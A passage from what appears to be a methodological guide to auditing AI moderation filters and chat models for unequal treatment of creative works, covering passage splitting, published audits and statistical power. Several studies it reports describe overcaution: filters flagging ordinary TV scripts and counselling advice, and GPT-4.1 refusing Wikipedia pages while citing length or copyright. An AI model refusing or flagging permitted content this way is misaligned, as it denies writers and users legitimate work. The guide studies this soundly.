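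Long texts often need splitting, and there is no standard size. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety handles 10,000 characters at a time, according to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, while Ayrshare, which offers a moderation service, recommends segments of under 2,000. A 12,000-word script would make about 7 passages of 10,000 characters or 35 of 2,000. Cutting at scene or paragraph breaks is better, since a cut at a fixed character count might separate a racist insult from the reply that condemns it. Some programs overlap the passages to avoid this, but a sentence in the overlap then has two chances to be flagged.

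The auditor should save everything the filter returns for every passage. A code library from RageAgainstThePixel splits long text for OpenAI's moderation endpoint and stops at the first flagged passage. That works for an operator who only wants to block the text, but an auditor using the library couldn't tell whether a novel had one flagged passage or fifty.

Auditors should also record failed requests. In *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that Korean texts caused 66% of the errors but made up 0.5% of the collection. A program that counted errors as passes would make the filter look unusually lenient towards Korean writers. The user got around the errors by sending smaller pieces. An auditor can do the same and report how many requests still fail for each group.

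### Turning passages into a verdict

Many operators would block a work if the filter flags any part of it. Suppose the filter has a chance *q* of wrongly flagging each passage, and the passages are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of *n* passages is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1%, the filter flags a work of 30 passages 26% of the time and a work of 100 passages 63% of the time. If one group's novels typically had 100 passages and another's had 30, the disparity ratio would be 2.4 even though the filter treated every passage alike.

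Real passages aren't independent, because violent scenes are concentrated in violent books. Suppose the flag rate still averages 1%, but the filter flags 10% of the passages in one novel out of ten and none in the other nine. It would flag about 10% of the novels, whether they had 30 passages or 100. An auditor therefore has to check how the flags cluster before attributing a gap to length.

There are other ways to combine passages. The three invented novels below have 20 passages each, and the filter flags any passage that scores above 0.5.

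| Novel | Passage scores | Any-flag rule | Average score | Share of passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One at 0.9, 19 at 0.1 | Flagged | 0.14 | 5% |
| B | All at 0.45 | Not flagged | 0.45 | 0% |
| C | Six at 0.6, 14 at 0.1 | Flagged | 0.25 | 30% |

Each method flags different novels. The any-flag rule resembles Iowa's library law, under which one description of a sex act is enough to exclude a book. An average reflects a work's general tone, but a single explicit scene barely changes the average for a long novel. The share of flagged passages doesn't rise with length, but a cut-off based on it can penalise short works. If an operator blocks works with more than 10% of their passages flagged, one mistaken flag is enough to block a five-passage story, while a 100-passage novel would need 11.

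If the auditor knows the operator's rule, they should use it. Otherwise, they can report the gap under each rule and compare works with similar numbers of passages.

### An audit of 100 television shows

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) published the first audit of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*. They had been asking ChatGPT to write scripts for existing television shows, and it frequently refused. To find out how much popular television the endpoint would block, they took 100 shows from a most-watched list on IMDb and collected synopses for all 1,392 first-season episodes. Each episode had up to three synopses, ranging from a single sentence to a scene-by-scene account.

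For each of the 3,309 synopses, the team had GPT-3.5 write two scripts and GPT-4 write one. They also found 81 real scripts online, one per show and nearly all for pilot episodes. Because the sources were unofficial, they checked each script against a synopsis.

The endpoint sometimes returned different results for the same text. The team ran one generated *Game of Thrones* script 100 times and found that the average scores began to settle after about 20 runs. They then ran each generated script 20 times and each real one 60 times.

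The endpoint flagged 69% of the real scripts, 18.6% of those generated by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of those generated by GPT-4. Among the real scripts, it flagged half of those rated TV-PG and 71% of those rated TV-14, although OpenAI allows 13-year-olds to use ChatGPT. Violence was by far the most common reason for a flag.

Most of these flags are false positives if the age ratings are the standard, but many are correct by the endpoint's own definitions. OpenAI's current guide describes the violence category as "content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which covers almost any crime drama. The guide uses a frame from a war film as its example of an image with a high violence score.

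#### Thresholds and normalised scores

The endpoint's scores run from 0 to 1, and Mahomed and colleagues noticed that the score needed for a flag differed between categories. To find each threshold, they looked for the highest score that hadn't produced a flag and the lowest score that had. With 269,578 results, they could often narrow it down very closely:

| Category | Highest score without a flag | Lowest score with a flag |
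|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.619996 | 0.6200015 |
| Sexual | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| Harassment | 0.4194 | 0.4201 |
| Hate | 0.338 | 0.566 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.009 | 0.014 |

The team then divided each score by the figure in the middle column to get a normalised score, so that in any category a value above 1 means a flag. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.81 for violence, which passes, and 1.19 for harassment, which is flagged. An auditor who compares raw scores across categories, as Proebsting and colleagues did when they took each text's highest score, can therefore rank two texts in the wrong order. The method is less certain for hate because few scripts scored near the threshold, so a new text that scored 0.45 might or might not get a flag.

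#### Genre and age rating

A linear regression on the GPT-3.5 results estimated that drama raised the probability of a flag by 26 percentage points, animation by 25, science fiction by 23, horror by 22, crime by 17, fantasy by 12 and thriller by 9, while mystery lowered it by 8. Each step up in age rating added only 4 points. Romance made no detectable difference, perhaps because GPT-3.5 avoided writing sexual scenes that might have been flagged.

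High harassment scores contributed a lot to the animation result, and the animated shows on the list include *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*, which are full of insults. A list with more children's cartoons would probably have given a different estimate. The number of scripts per episode may also have affected the results. The regression predicted whether each episode was flagged, and an episode with all three synopses had six GPT-3.5 scripts, while most had four. Genres with more detailed fan-written synopses may therefore have had more chances to be flagged.

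Mahomed and colleagues also looked at episodes that IMDb users had tagged with words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "blind person". Some average scores differed; for example, episodes with lesbian-related tags scored higher for sexual content than those with gay or straight tags. But few episodes had any given tag, and the team drew no conclusion about bias. The audit is good evidence that the endpoint flagged a lot of ordinary television, but weak evidence about which groups' stories it flagged most.

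### How much length explains

The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, about 20 times the 576-word average of the generated scripts in a pilot test. This difference in length may explain some of the contrast between 69% and 18%, which doesn't necessarily show that real television is much harsher than GPT's imitations.

A rough calculation shows how much length could matter. Suppose every 576-word stretch of a real script had the same 18.6% chance of a flag as a GPT-3.5 script, and one flagged stretch was enough to flag the whole script. If the stretches were independent, the endpoint would flag more than 98% of real scripts. A rate of 69% would need only a 5.6% chance per stretch. Length could therefore explain the whole contrast, and the real scripts might even be milder page for page. That is plausible, since a generated script fits a whole episode's plot into two or three pages.

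However, the calculation depends on treating a script as a series of separate tests. The team's description of its method doesn't mention splitting scripts, so the endpoint may have produced a single score for each one. A long script could then score higher because it contains more violence, or lower because the violence makes up a small part of it, and the audit didn't test which.

Other differences between the two sets could contribute. Real scripts scored relatively high for sexual content, which the generated scripts mostly lacked. Some of GPT-4's outputs were partly or wholly refusals, which a filter is unlikely to flag. The real scripts also had three times as many runs. If the team counted a script as flagged when any of its runs was flagged, as they did in their pilot test, the extra runs gave borderline scripts more chances to be flagged. A script with a 2% chance of a flag on each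 run would get at least one flag 33% of the time in 20 runs and 70% of the time in 60.

A fairer comparison would use the same episodes for both sets, cut the real scripts into 576-word passages, and run every passage the same number of times. If the endpoint still flagged real passages more often than generated scripts, length and repetition couldn't explain the difference.

### What replaced the audited version

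The 69% figure describes a filter that no longer exists, so nobody can repeat the audit exactly. Mahomed and colleagues tested version 006 of OpenAI's text moderation model. Within weeks, OpenAI had moved to version 007, which behaved quite differently in their preliminary tests, and they could no longer run 006. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the replacement, omni-moderation, which is based on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the older series shut down in October 2025, and the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used to generate the scripts were due to shut down by late October 2026.

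Omni-moderation was still the current endpoint in November 2026. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy tests on tweets, forum posts and online comments, which provide little evidence of accuracy on scripts or novels. Nobody seems to have published a test of full television scripts on the new endpoint, but two studies have used other long texts.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages through the endpoint every week. It flagged 2.4% of them, and violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content. The flagged pages included descriptions of police dramas and an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The sensitivity to violence that the television audit found seems to have persisted, at least in part, after the model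 changed. The overall rates aren't comparable, because most encyclopedia articles contain much less violence than a television drama.

*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 real counselling transcripts through three filters, five times each, and used the majority verdict. The share flagged was 2% for Omni-moderation, 1% for Google's ShieldGemma and 28% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category the other two filters lack, which covers financial, medical and legal advice. Counsellors give advice, so Llama Guard was applying its own rules to ordinary sessions. An auditor who recorded only the yes-or-no flags would have missed this.

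A low flag rate doesn't show that a filter is accurate either. Two of the researchers marked which transcripts contained harmful content, and omni-moderation caught only 9% of it. Llama Guard caught 34%, but the published accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about a third of the harmless material, so it did hardly better than chance. These figures don't quite match the overall flag rates and may cover slightly different text. A filter this inaccurate could flag two groups' memoirs equally often and still be useless to both groups.

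### Web chat and programming interfaces

Auditors usually query a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of texts. Most people use a website or app, where the rules may differ. In 2023, Mahomed and colleagues found that the ChatGPT website could highlight an answer in orange with a warning, or remove it and show a red notice. The API returned the text in every case and left the developer to decide what to do with it.

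For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini and ChatGPT through both routes in October 2025. Two of the researchers and two AI models then judged which answer in each pair was more restricted. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 100, in which one route was stricter.

| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
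|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The web was stricter in all six comparisons, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the judge. The researchers found the web stricter in 9 pairs and the API stricter in 5. A split tilted at least that far towards the web would happen by chance about one time in five. The researchers' verdicts on ChatGPT agreed with Claude's in 14% of cases. A separate classifier rated ChatGPT's web answers far more restricted than its API answers (86% against 26%), but rated Gemini's web answers less restricted than its API answers (78% against 89%).

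Lipphardt and colleagues asked each question only once per route, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. They also included no harmless questions as a control. Their results are a good reason to check both routes but don't establish that web chat is generally much stricter.

Checking both the API and the website takes a lot of work. When one team tried to automate its website queries, the sites blocked the attempt, and the team had to enter each query by hand. An auditor with 400 books could run them all through the API, then enter a random 40 on the website by hand to see whether the verdicts agree.

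### Language and location

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a larger study by the same team (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues), collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models. The team sent 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages from 12 countries. They counted outright refusals as "hard" moderation and evasive, incomplete or heavily qualified answers as "soft" moderation.

Models restricted 34% of answers in Zulu, 28% in German and 22% in Portuguese. German had the most outright refusals, at 13%, compared with about 9% for Zulu, but Zulu had the most soft moderation. An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that German speakers fared worse than Zulu speakers, even though models restricted more answers in Zulu overall. Native speakers checked the text, most of which was machine-translated, but awkward phrasing could still explain some of the difference.

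The results by country are harder to interpret because the available models differed. Queries from Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33% compared with an average of 29.8%. But OpenAI's and Google's models weren't available there, including GPT-4.1, the least restrictive model in the study. Only Cuba and Iran, where DeepSeek's was the only online model available, had rates that weren't significantly lower than Russia's. The mix of models may therefore explain the ranking, much as the mix of collections explained part of the high ratio for men in Proebsting and colleagues' audit.

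Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when the query came from India, compared with about 35% when it came from Germany and 29% when it came from Brazil. An auditor should therefore send all queries from one country, or test every work from each country used.

A downloaded copy of a model can also give different results from the online service. The study's results section reports that DeepSeek's online service gave soft-moderated answers 26.8% of the time and the downloaded version 23.2%, but its abstract swaps the two figures.

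### Changes over time

Dai and colleagues built their system to track such changes. They tested the moderation endpoint and also asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each Wikipedia page. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Neither GPT-5 nor the endpoint showed a similar rise. The topic had only about ten pages, so the rise amounts to roughly four pages.

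After refusals of pages about abortion also rose, the team repeated some requests, because a single run can mislead. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" in all 100 repeats and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular monitoring. A single run would have recorded that page as accepted a quarter of the time.

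The moderation endpoint gave inconsistent verdicts too, on 92 pages over the study, which is more than the 75 or so it flagged in an average week. Many of the flagged pages must have scored close to a threshold, where a small change in the score reverses the verdict.

An auditor can guard against changes to the filter during the audit by submitting the works in random order. If all the hip-hop songs went through in the first week and all the country songs in the third, the effect of an update in between could look like a difference in how the filter treats the two genres.

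#### Refusals for other reasons

In the first round of monitoring, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited length. The model repeated many longer pages, so length may not have been the real cause. When the team cut the refused pages to 19,000 characters and tried again, only some requests succeeded. The GPT models also sometimes cited copyright, even though Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

Copyright is a more serious obstacle with songs and novels, most of which aren't free to copy. An auditor who asks a chat model to repeat a song may end up measuring the model's copyright rules. Supplying the lyrics and asking for a verdict is safer, but the wording of the request still matters. In Yu and colleagues' study of restricted books, the gaps varied widely with the wording. Either way, the auditor should record the stated reason for each refusal and count refusals over length or copyright separately.

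#### Recording the version

Model names ending in "latest" can point to different models in different months. OpenAI offers dated versions, which it calls snapshots, so that behaviour stays consistent. The snapshot for omni-moderation is omni-moderation-2024-09-26. An auditor should record that name along with the date and country of each query, the route, the exact prompt, any settings, and the full response. OpenAI warns in its guide that rules based on category scores may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model, so an auditor shouldn't carry thresholds recovered in one audit over to the next.

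A snapshot won't always be available. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5, which both Dai's and Lipphardt's teams tested, on 11 December 2026. Filters with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard, are easier to preserve because the auditor can keep a copy.

When a provider doesn't date its filter's versions, a fixed set of reference texts can help an auditor identify changes. Dai and colleagues wanted to date results from OpenAI's older endpoint, so they sent it texts from an earlier audit that had saved its outputs. The new outputs matched the saved ones, and the researchers labelled the version "July 2024". An auditor can similarly run the same 100 varied passages at the start, middle and end of an audit. If the scores shift by more than they normally do between runs, the filter has probably changed.

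### Testing whether a model recognises a famous work

A model may judge a famous work partly by its reputation. Mahomed and colleagues worried about a related problem, that GPT would write a script from its memory of the show, so they replaced the names of the characters and the three leading actors with labels such as "Character A". Some nicknames and misspelled names remained, and the researchers didn't test whether the models still recognised the shows.

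An auditor can test whether a chat model recognizes a book by hiding a character's name in a passage and asking the model to supply it. If the name is unusual and appears nowhere else in the passage, a correct answer very likely comes from memory. Running the same test on books published after the model's training ended shows how often it guesses correctly.

An auditor can't question a moderation endpoint this way, but the endpoint may still recognise famous works, especially as omni-moderation is based on GPT-4o. The auditor can instead run each passage twice, once with its original names and once with invented names that suggest the same gender, period and ethnic background. Invented names are better than labels like "Character A", which make the text look artificial.

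Changing the names might affect the score even for an unknown book, so the test needs little-known works as a control. Suppose that replacing the original names with invented ones reduces the number of flagged books from 12 to 7 among 40 famous novels, and from 12 to 11 among 40 little-known ones. The extra fall of four suggests that the filter flagged some of the famous novels because it recognized them.

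The auditor should make this comparison separately for each group. If a model recognises more of the white authors' novels than the Black authors' and is more lenient with books it knows as classics, the resulting gap would affect readers but might not appear in an audit of new or obscure novels.

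## How many works an audit needs

Mahomed and colleagues had 1,392 television episodes, but so few carried any one identity tag that the team drew no conclusion about bias. Before collecting works, an auditor can reduce this risk by calculating how many a comparison needs.

### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real gap. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which means they expect to miss one real gap in five. They also set a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none.

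Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that experiments with too little statistical power are common in research on language technology. In one of their examples, two models answer the same 500 questions and get the same result on 90% of them, but one model is truly better by 2 percentage points. A test would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time. The same arithmetic applies to 500 matched pairs of songs in which the filter flags only the hip-hop song in 6% of pairs and only the country song in 4%.

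A small audit can exaggerate the differences it finds. With 500 items, a true difference of 2 points reaches significance only when chance inflates it, so the significant results would average about 4 points. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the average exaggeration falls to about 10%. If auditors publish only their significant results, small audits will make filters look more biased than they are.

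### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

In the invented label test, the 18 discordant pairs split 14 to 4, with the larger number flagged only under the rap label. The other 182 songs got the same verdict both times, so they can't show which label does worse. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the discordant pairs. If the label made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* pairs going one way and *c* the other,

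*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

and a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Here *z* is 10 / √18 = 2.36, and a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 1.8% of the time.

This version of the test is approximate. An exact version, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities, gives 3.1%, and a compromise called the mid-*p* test gives 1.9%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions across 9,595 scenarios. Even with 100 pairs, the exact test raised a false alarm barely more than 3% of the time, under the 5% allowed, so it missed more real differences than it needed to. The mid-*p* test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it had nearly as much power as the approximate test, which makes it a good default for an audit.

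Every version of the test has little power when there are only a few discordant pairs. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, planned an audit of whether language models treat Iraq's regional and religious groups alike. Using the exact test, they calculated how lopsided the true split must be for 80% power. With 6 discordant pairs it must be 96 to 4, with 15 it must be 84 to 16, and with 25 it must be 77 to 23. They therefore raised the number of pairs in their refusal test from 30 to 50. They still expect to detect only strong asymmetries, because if 30% of the 50 pairs are discordant, only 15 will count in the test.

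### Calculating the number of pairs

Let *ψ* be the share of pairs that are discordant and *δ* the difference between the two flag rates. The number of pairs needed is

*n* = (*z*₁₋α/₂ √*ψ* + *z*₁₋β √(*ψ* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

where *z*₁₋α/₂ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and *z*₁₋β is 0.84 for 80% power. The formula is usually credited to a 1987 article by Connor. If a fifth of the pairs are discordant and the auditor wants to detect a 5-point gap,

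*n* = (1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.1975)² / 0.0025 ≈ 626 pairs

The table gives the results for other values.

| Discordant pairs | 3-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,306 | 469 | 116 |
| 20% | 1,742 | 626 | 155 |
| 30% | 2,614 | 940 | 234 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs an audit needs. A gap of a given size is also harder to detect when more of the pairs are discordant, even though the test uses only those pairs. With a 5-point gap and 15% discordant pairs, the split is 10% against 5%, or 2 to 1. With 30% discordant pairs, it is 17.5% against 12.5%, or 1.4 to 1, which is closer to the even split expected if there were no gap.

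The label test needs fewer songs because both versions of a song have the same words, so only 9% of its pairs were discordant. At that rate, detecting a 5-point gap takes 281 songs. If the auditor instead paired different songs at random, with the same flag rates of 22% and 17%, about 32% of the pairs would be discordant, and the auditor would need about 990 pairs, or 1,980 songs. Pairing different songs that are well matched would take a number somewhere in between.

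In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) measured the benefit of pairing in 40 real comparisons between language models that had answered the same questions. A formula for unpaired data typically required about twice as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala also described the easy mistake of taking the sample size from an unpaired calculator and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the paired results. With three of the five formulas and programs he tried, this gave 515 questions when the correct answer was 1,028.

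The share of discordant pairs is hard to guess, so the auditor should estimate it from a pilot or try several values. The auditor can also correct the guess partway through. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026), which concerns medical trials, keeps the target difference fixed and re-estimates only the share of discordant pairs. An assistant could count the discordant pairs among the first 200 pairs and tell the auditor the total, but not which group did worse. Repeatedly checking for a significant gap and stopping when one appears is not valid, because anyone who continues long enough will eventually find one by chance.

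If the number of works is already fixed, the auditor can instead calculate the smallest gap that the audit would detect 80% of the time, which is roughly 2.8 × √(*ψ*/*n*). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this formula to a comparison with 200 items, of which 35 were discordant, and gets 8.3 points. If an audit of that size finds no gap, there could still be one of several points.

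### Why repeated prompts don't add works

Asking about each novel 20 times only partly makes up for having too few novels. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that repeats reduce the uncertainty from the model's changing answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which in an audit is the choice of works.

In one of Miller's examples, an evaluation compares two models on 198 questions. The smallest difference it can detect is about 13 points if it asks each question once, and about 7.5 if it asks each ten times. By the same formula, infinitely many repeats would lower this only to 6.6 points, while doubling the number of questions and asking each ten times would lower it to 5.4.

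Some auditors avoid repeated runs by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. A model that labels a novel unsuitable in 55% of runs might do so every time at zero temperature. In Miller's example, setting the temperature to zero triples the variation between questions.

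### The design effect

It is also wrong to count every answer as a separate observation, because answers about the same book tend to be alike. The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers per book and *ρ* is the correlation between answers about the same book. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry as much information.

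Yu and colleagues treated their 40,800 answers, 102 for each of 400 books, as independent. If *ρ* were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 101 × 0.1 = 11.1, and the answers would carry as much information as about 3,700 independent ones. The value 0.1 is an assumption, since the team didn't publish an estimate of *ρ*. The table shows how the result changes with *ρ*. Its last column gives the margin of error for the difference in warnings between challenged and unchallenged books, calculated from the average warning rates.

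| *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40,800 | ±0.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 20,300 | ±1.3 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 3,700 | ±3.1 |
| 0.5 | 51.5 | 790 | ±6.7 |
| 1 | 102 | 400 | ±9.5 |

The average warning gap of 9 to 11 points is unlikely to be chance unless *ρ* is close to 1. Some smaller results are less secure. When the team asked for a plot summary, warnings were 2.7 points more common for challenged books, a difference that was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. Each of the six models answered that question once per book. If *ρ* were 0.2 for those answers, the design effect would be 2 and the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

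Design effects can be large in practice. Miller recalculated the standard error, a measure of how far an average is likely to be from the true value, for a reading test with many questions about each passage. It rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a design effect of about 9. Kotawala examined the ten best models on a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The test was too small to reliably detect a difference of the reported size for four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking, or for six after allowing for similarity within subjects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

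### Estimating the uncertainty from the data

Once the answers are in, the auditor no longer has to assume a value for *ρ*. If every book has the same number of answers, the simplest method is to average each book's answers and compare the 400 averages.

Resampling by book, also called a cluster bootstrap, works for more complicated measures too. For the study of restricted books, it would go like this:

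1. Draw 200 challenged books at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the unchallenged books.
3. Take all 102 answers for every book drawn, and calculate the gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps form a 95% confidence interval.

In a matched audit, the auditor draws whole pairs instead. Drawing individual answers would defeat the purpose, because it treats them as independent again.

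*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* resampled whole documents only to measure how far the filters agreed with one another. For each group's flag rates, it used Wilson intervals, which treat every sentence as independent. Alseelawi and Aljumaily warn that such intervals are too narrow when items come from the same template. Central America's sentences are probably repetitive, so the published intervals for its flag rates are likely to be much too narrow. Resampling documents might not be enough either, because copies of one text can appear in many documents, so the auditor would have to resample websites.

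A mixed model is the main alternative. It is a regression that gives each book its own tendency to attract warnings:

log odds of a warning = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (1 for challenged, 0 for unchallenged) + *u*

where *u* differs from book to book and averages zero. The model estimates how widely *u* varies and takes this into account in the uncertainty of *b*₁. The auditor can add similar terms for artists, questions or raters. Card and colleagues used such models for studies in which people rate texts, because some raters are harsher than others. They found that the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, usually has too little power to detect anything but large differences. Auditors who rely on readers for their reference labels should keep that in mind.

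Neither method makes 17 questions representative of everything a parent or teacher might ask. The gaps in that study varied so much between questions that a claim about questions in general would also have to account for the choice of questions.

### Works by the same artist

Songs by the same artist resemble each other, much as answers about the same book do. Suppose an auditor has 200 hip-hop songs, ten from each of 20 artists, and the verdicts on one artist's songs have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 songs provide about as much information as 71 independent songs. With two songs from each of 100 artists, the design effect falls to 1.2, and the 200 songs are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. The same problem arises with episodes of one television series and novels by one author.

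It is therefore better to spread the works across many artists and to resample artists instead of songs. Resampling is easiest if the auditor pairs artists as well as songs, for example by matching two songs by one rapper with two songs by one country singer. With only a dozen artists in each group, neither resampling nor a mixed model gives a dependable interval, so it makes sense to find more artists.

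A formula may not be enough for a design this complicated, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The auditor writes a short program that generates invented verdicts with the assumed gap, discordance and similarity between songs, then runs the planned test on them. The auditor repeats this several thousand times, and the power is the share of runs in which the test finds the gap. Calculating power afterwards from the gap the audit found is pointless because it only restates the test result.

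### Ratios built on few flags

A disparity ratio means little when it rests on too few flags. If two groups have equal numbers of works, 3 flags against 1, 30 against 10 and 300 against 100 all give a ratio of 3, but the 95% confidence intervals are 0.24 to 158, 1.4 to 6.9 and 2.4 to 3.8, respectively. The width of the interval depends mostly on the smaller count, so adding works only to the group that already has plenty of flags hardly narrows it.

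Yu and colleagues found a ninefold refusal ratio, but it is based on only 27 refusals against 3, so its confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 46. That interval assumes each refusal is independent, and it would probably be wider if they are not.

### Testing many groups and categories

Nine groups and ten categories of harm make 90 comparisons. Even if the filter treated every group alike, four or five comparisons would probably look significant at the 5% level, so an auditor who reports only those has not shown disparate impact.

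The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the problem. The auditor ranks the *p*-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme if there were no gap) from smallest to largest, and compares the *k*th of *m* values with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The largest *k* whose *p*-value is within its limit marks the cut-off, and every comparison up to that rank counts as significant. Holm's procedure is stricter. It compares the *k*th value with 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1) and stops at the first failure. Here are the six smallest *p*-values from an invented audit with ten comparisons:

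| Rank | *p*-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |

Without a correction, all six results would count. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the first four count, including the third, which misses its own limit but is included because the fourth meets its limit. Only the first two count under the Holm correction. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to at most 5%, provided that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. It suits a broad search for gaps that someone will follow up. Holm keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, so it is the better choice when the audit will be used to accuse a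 named filter.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately within each kind of identity, and left seven of 17 world regions out of its tests because they had fewer than 50 sentences. Alseelawi and Aljumaily used Holm's procedure and decided in advance which tests to group together. Otherwise, an auditor could make a weak result count as significant by putting it in a smaller group of tests.

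Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of works an audit needs. If an auditor divides the 5% level equally among nine group comparisons, the 626 pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap become about 1,040 pairs for each comparison. It is usually better to name one or two main comparisons and label the rest exploratory. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for paired comparisons, can handle the calculations and account for repeated answers and multiple tests.

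### Claiming that there is no disparity

A company that wants to show its filter has no important gap needs an equivalence test, because a small audit will often find no significant gap even when a large one exists. The company first chooses a margin, the largest gap it would consider unimportant, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the company can reject, at the 5% level, the possibility that the gap is larger than the margin in either direction.

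Suppose the margin is 5 points and two auditors each run a label test:

| | Songs | Flagged only as rap | Flagged only as country | Gap | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 80 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 points | −3.3 to 8.3 |
| Second audit | 200 | 11 | 9 | 1 point | −2.7 to 4.7 |

McNemar's test shows no significant gap in either audit. The second audit supports the claim that any gap is smaller than 5 points, but the first is inconclusive.

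Showing equivalence takes slightly more pairs than detecting a gap. If a fifth of the pairs are discordant and there is no true gap, an audit needs about 685 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that any gap is under 5 points. The company must also choose this margin before seeing the results, because afterward it could always pick one wide enough to show equivalence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixed its margins in advance for this reason.

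### A plan to fix in advance

Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis before testing any model. An auditor comparing hip-hop with country songs could commit to a similar plan:

1. Ask one main question, which is whether the filter flags hip-hop songs that readers approved for thirteen-year-olds more often than matched country songs. Treat results by decade or harm category as exploratory, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to them.
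2. Aim for 80% power to detect a 5-point gap. If a fifth of the pairs are discordant, this takes 626 pairs. Allow two songs per artist, assume a correlation of 0.2, and multiply by 1.2 to get 752. Collect 800 to allow for failed requests.
3. Have someone review the pairs before the filter runs. When Alseelawi reviewed the first 25 groups of test items for the Iraqi audit, 24 needed correction.
4. Run each song five times, save all five results, and count the song as flagged if at least three are flags. Each song then contributes one verdict.
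5. After 200 pairs, have an assistant count the discordant ones without revealing their direction. If the share is 30% instead of 20%, raise the target to about 1,130 pairs. Make this adjustment once.
6. Run two checks. Compare two sets of runs on identical songs, which should show no gap, and then add swear words to a few mild songs, which should produce flags if the filter reacts to swearing.
7. Resample artists to get a 95% interval for the main gap, and report McNemar's test alongside it. If the interval excludes zero, report a gap.
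8. Use a margin of 5 points for equivalence. A gap can be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin, in which case report it as real but small. If the result is neither significant nor inside the margin, call it inconclusive and give the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected.
9. Publish the flag counts for both groups, the number of artists, and every departure from the plan with its date and reason.

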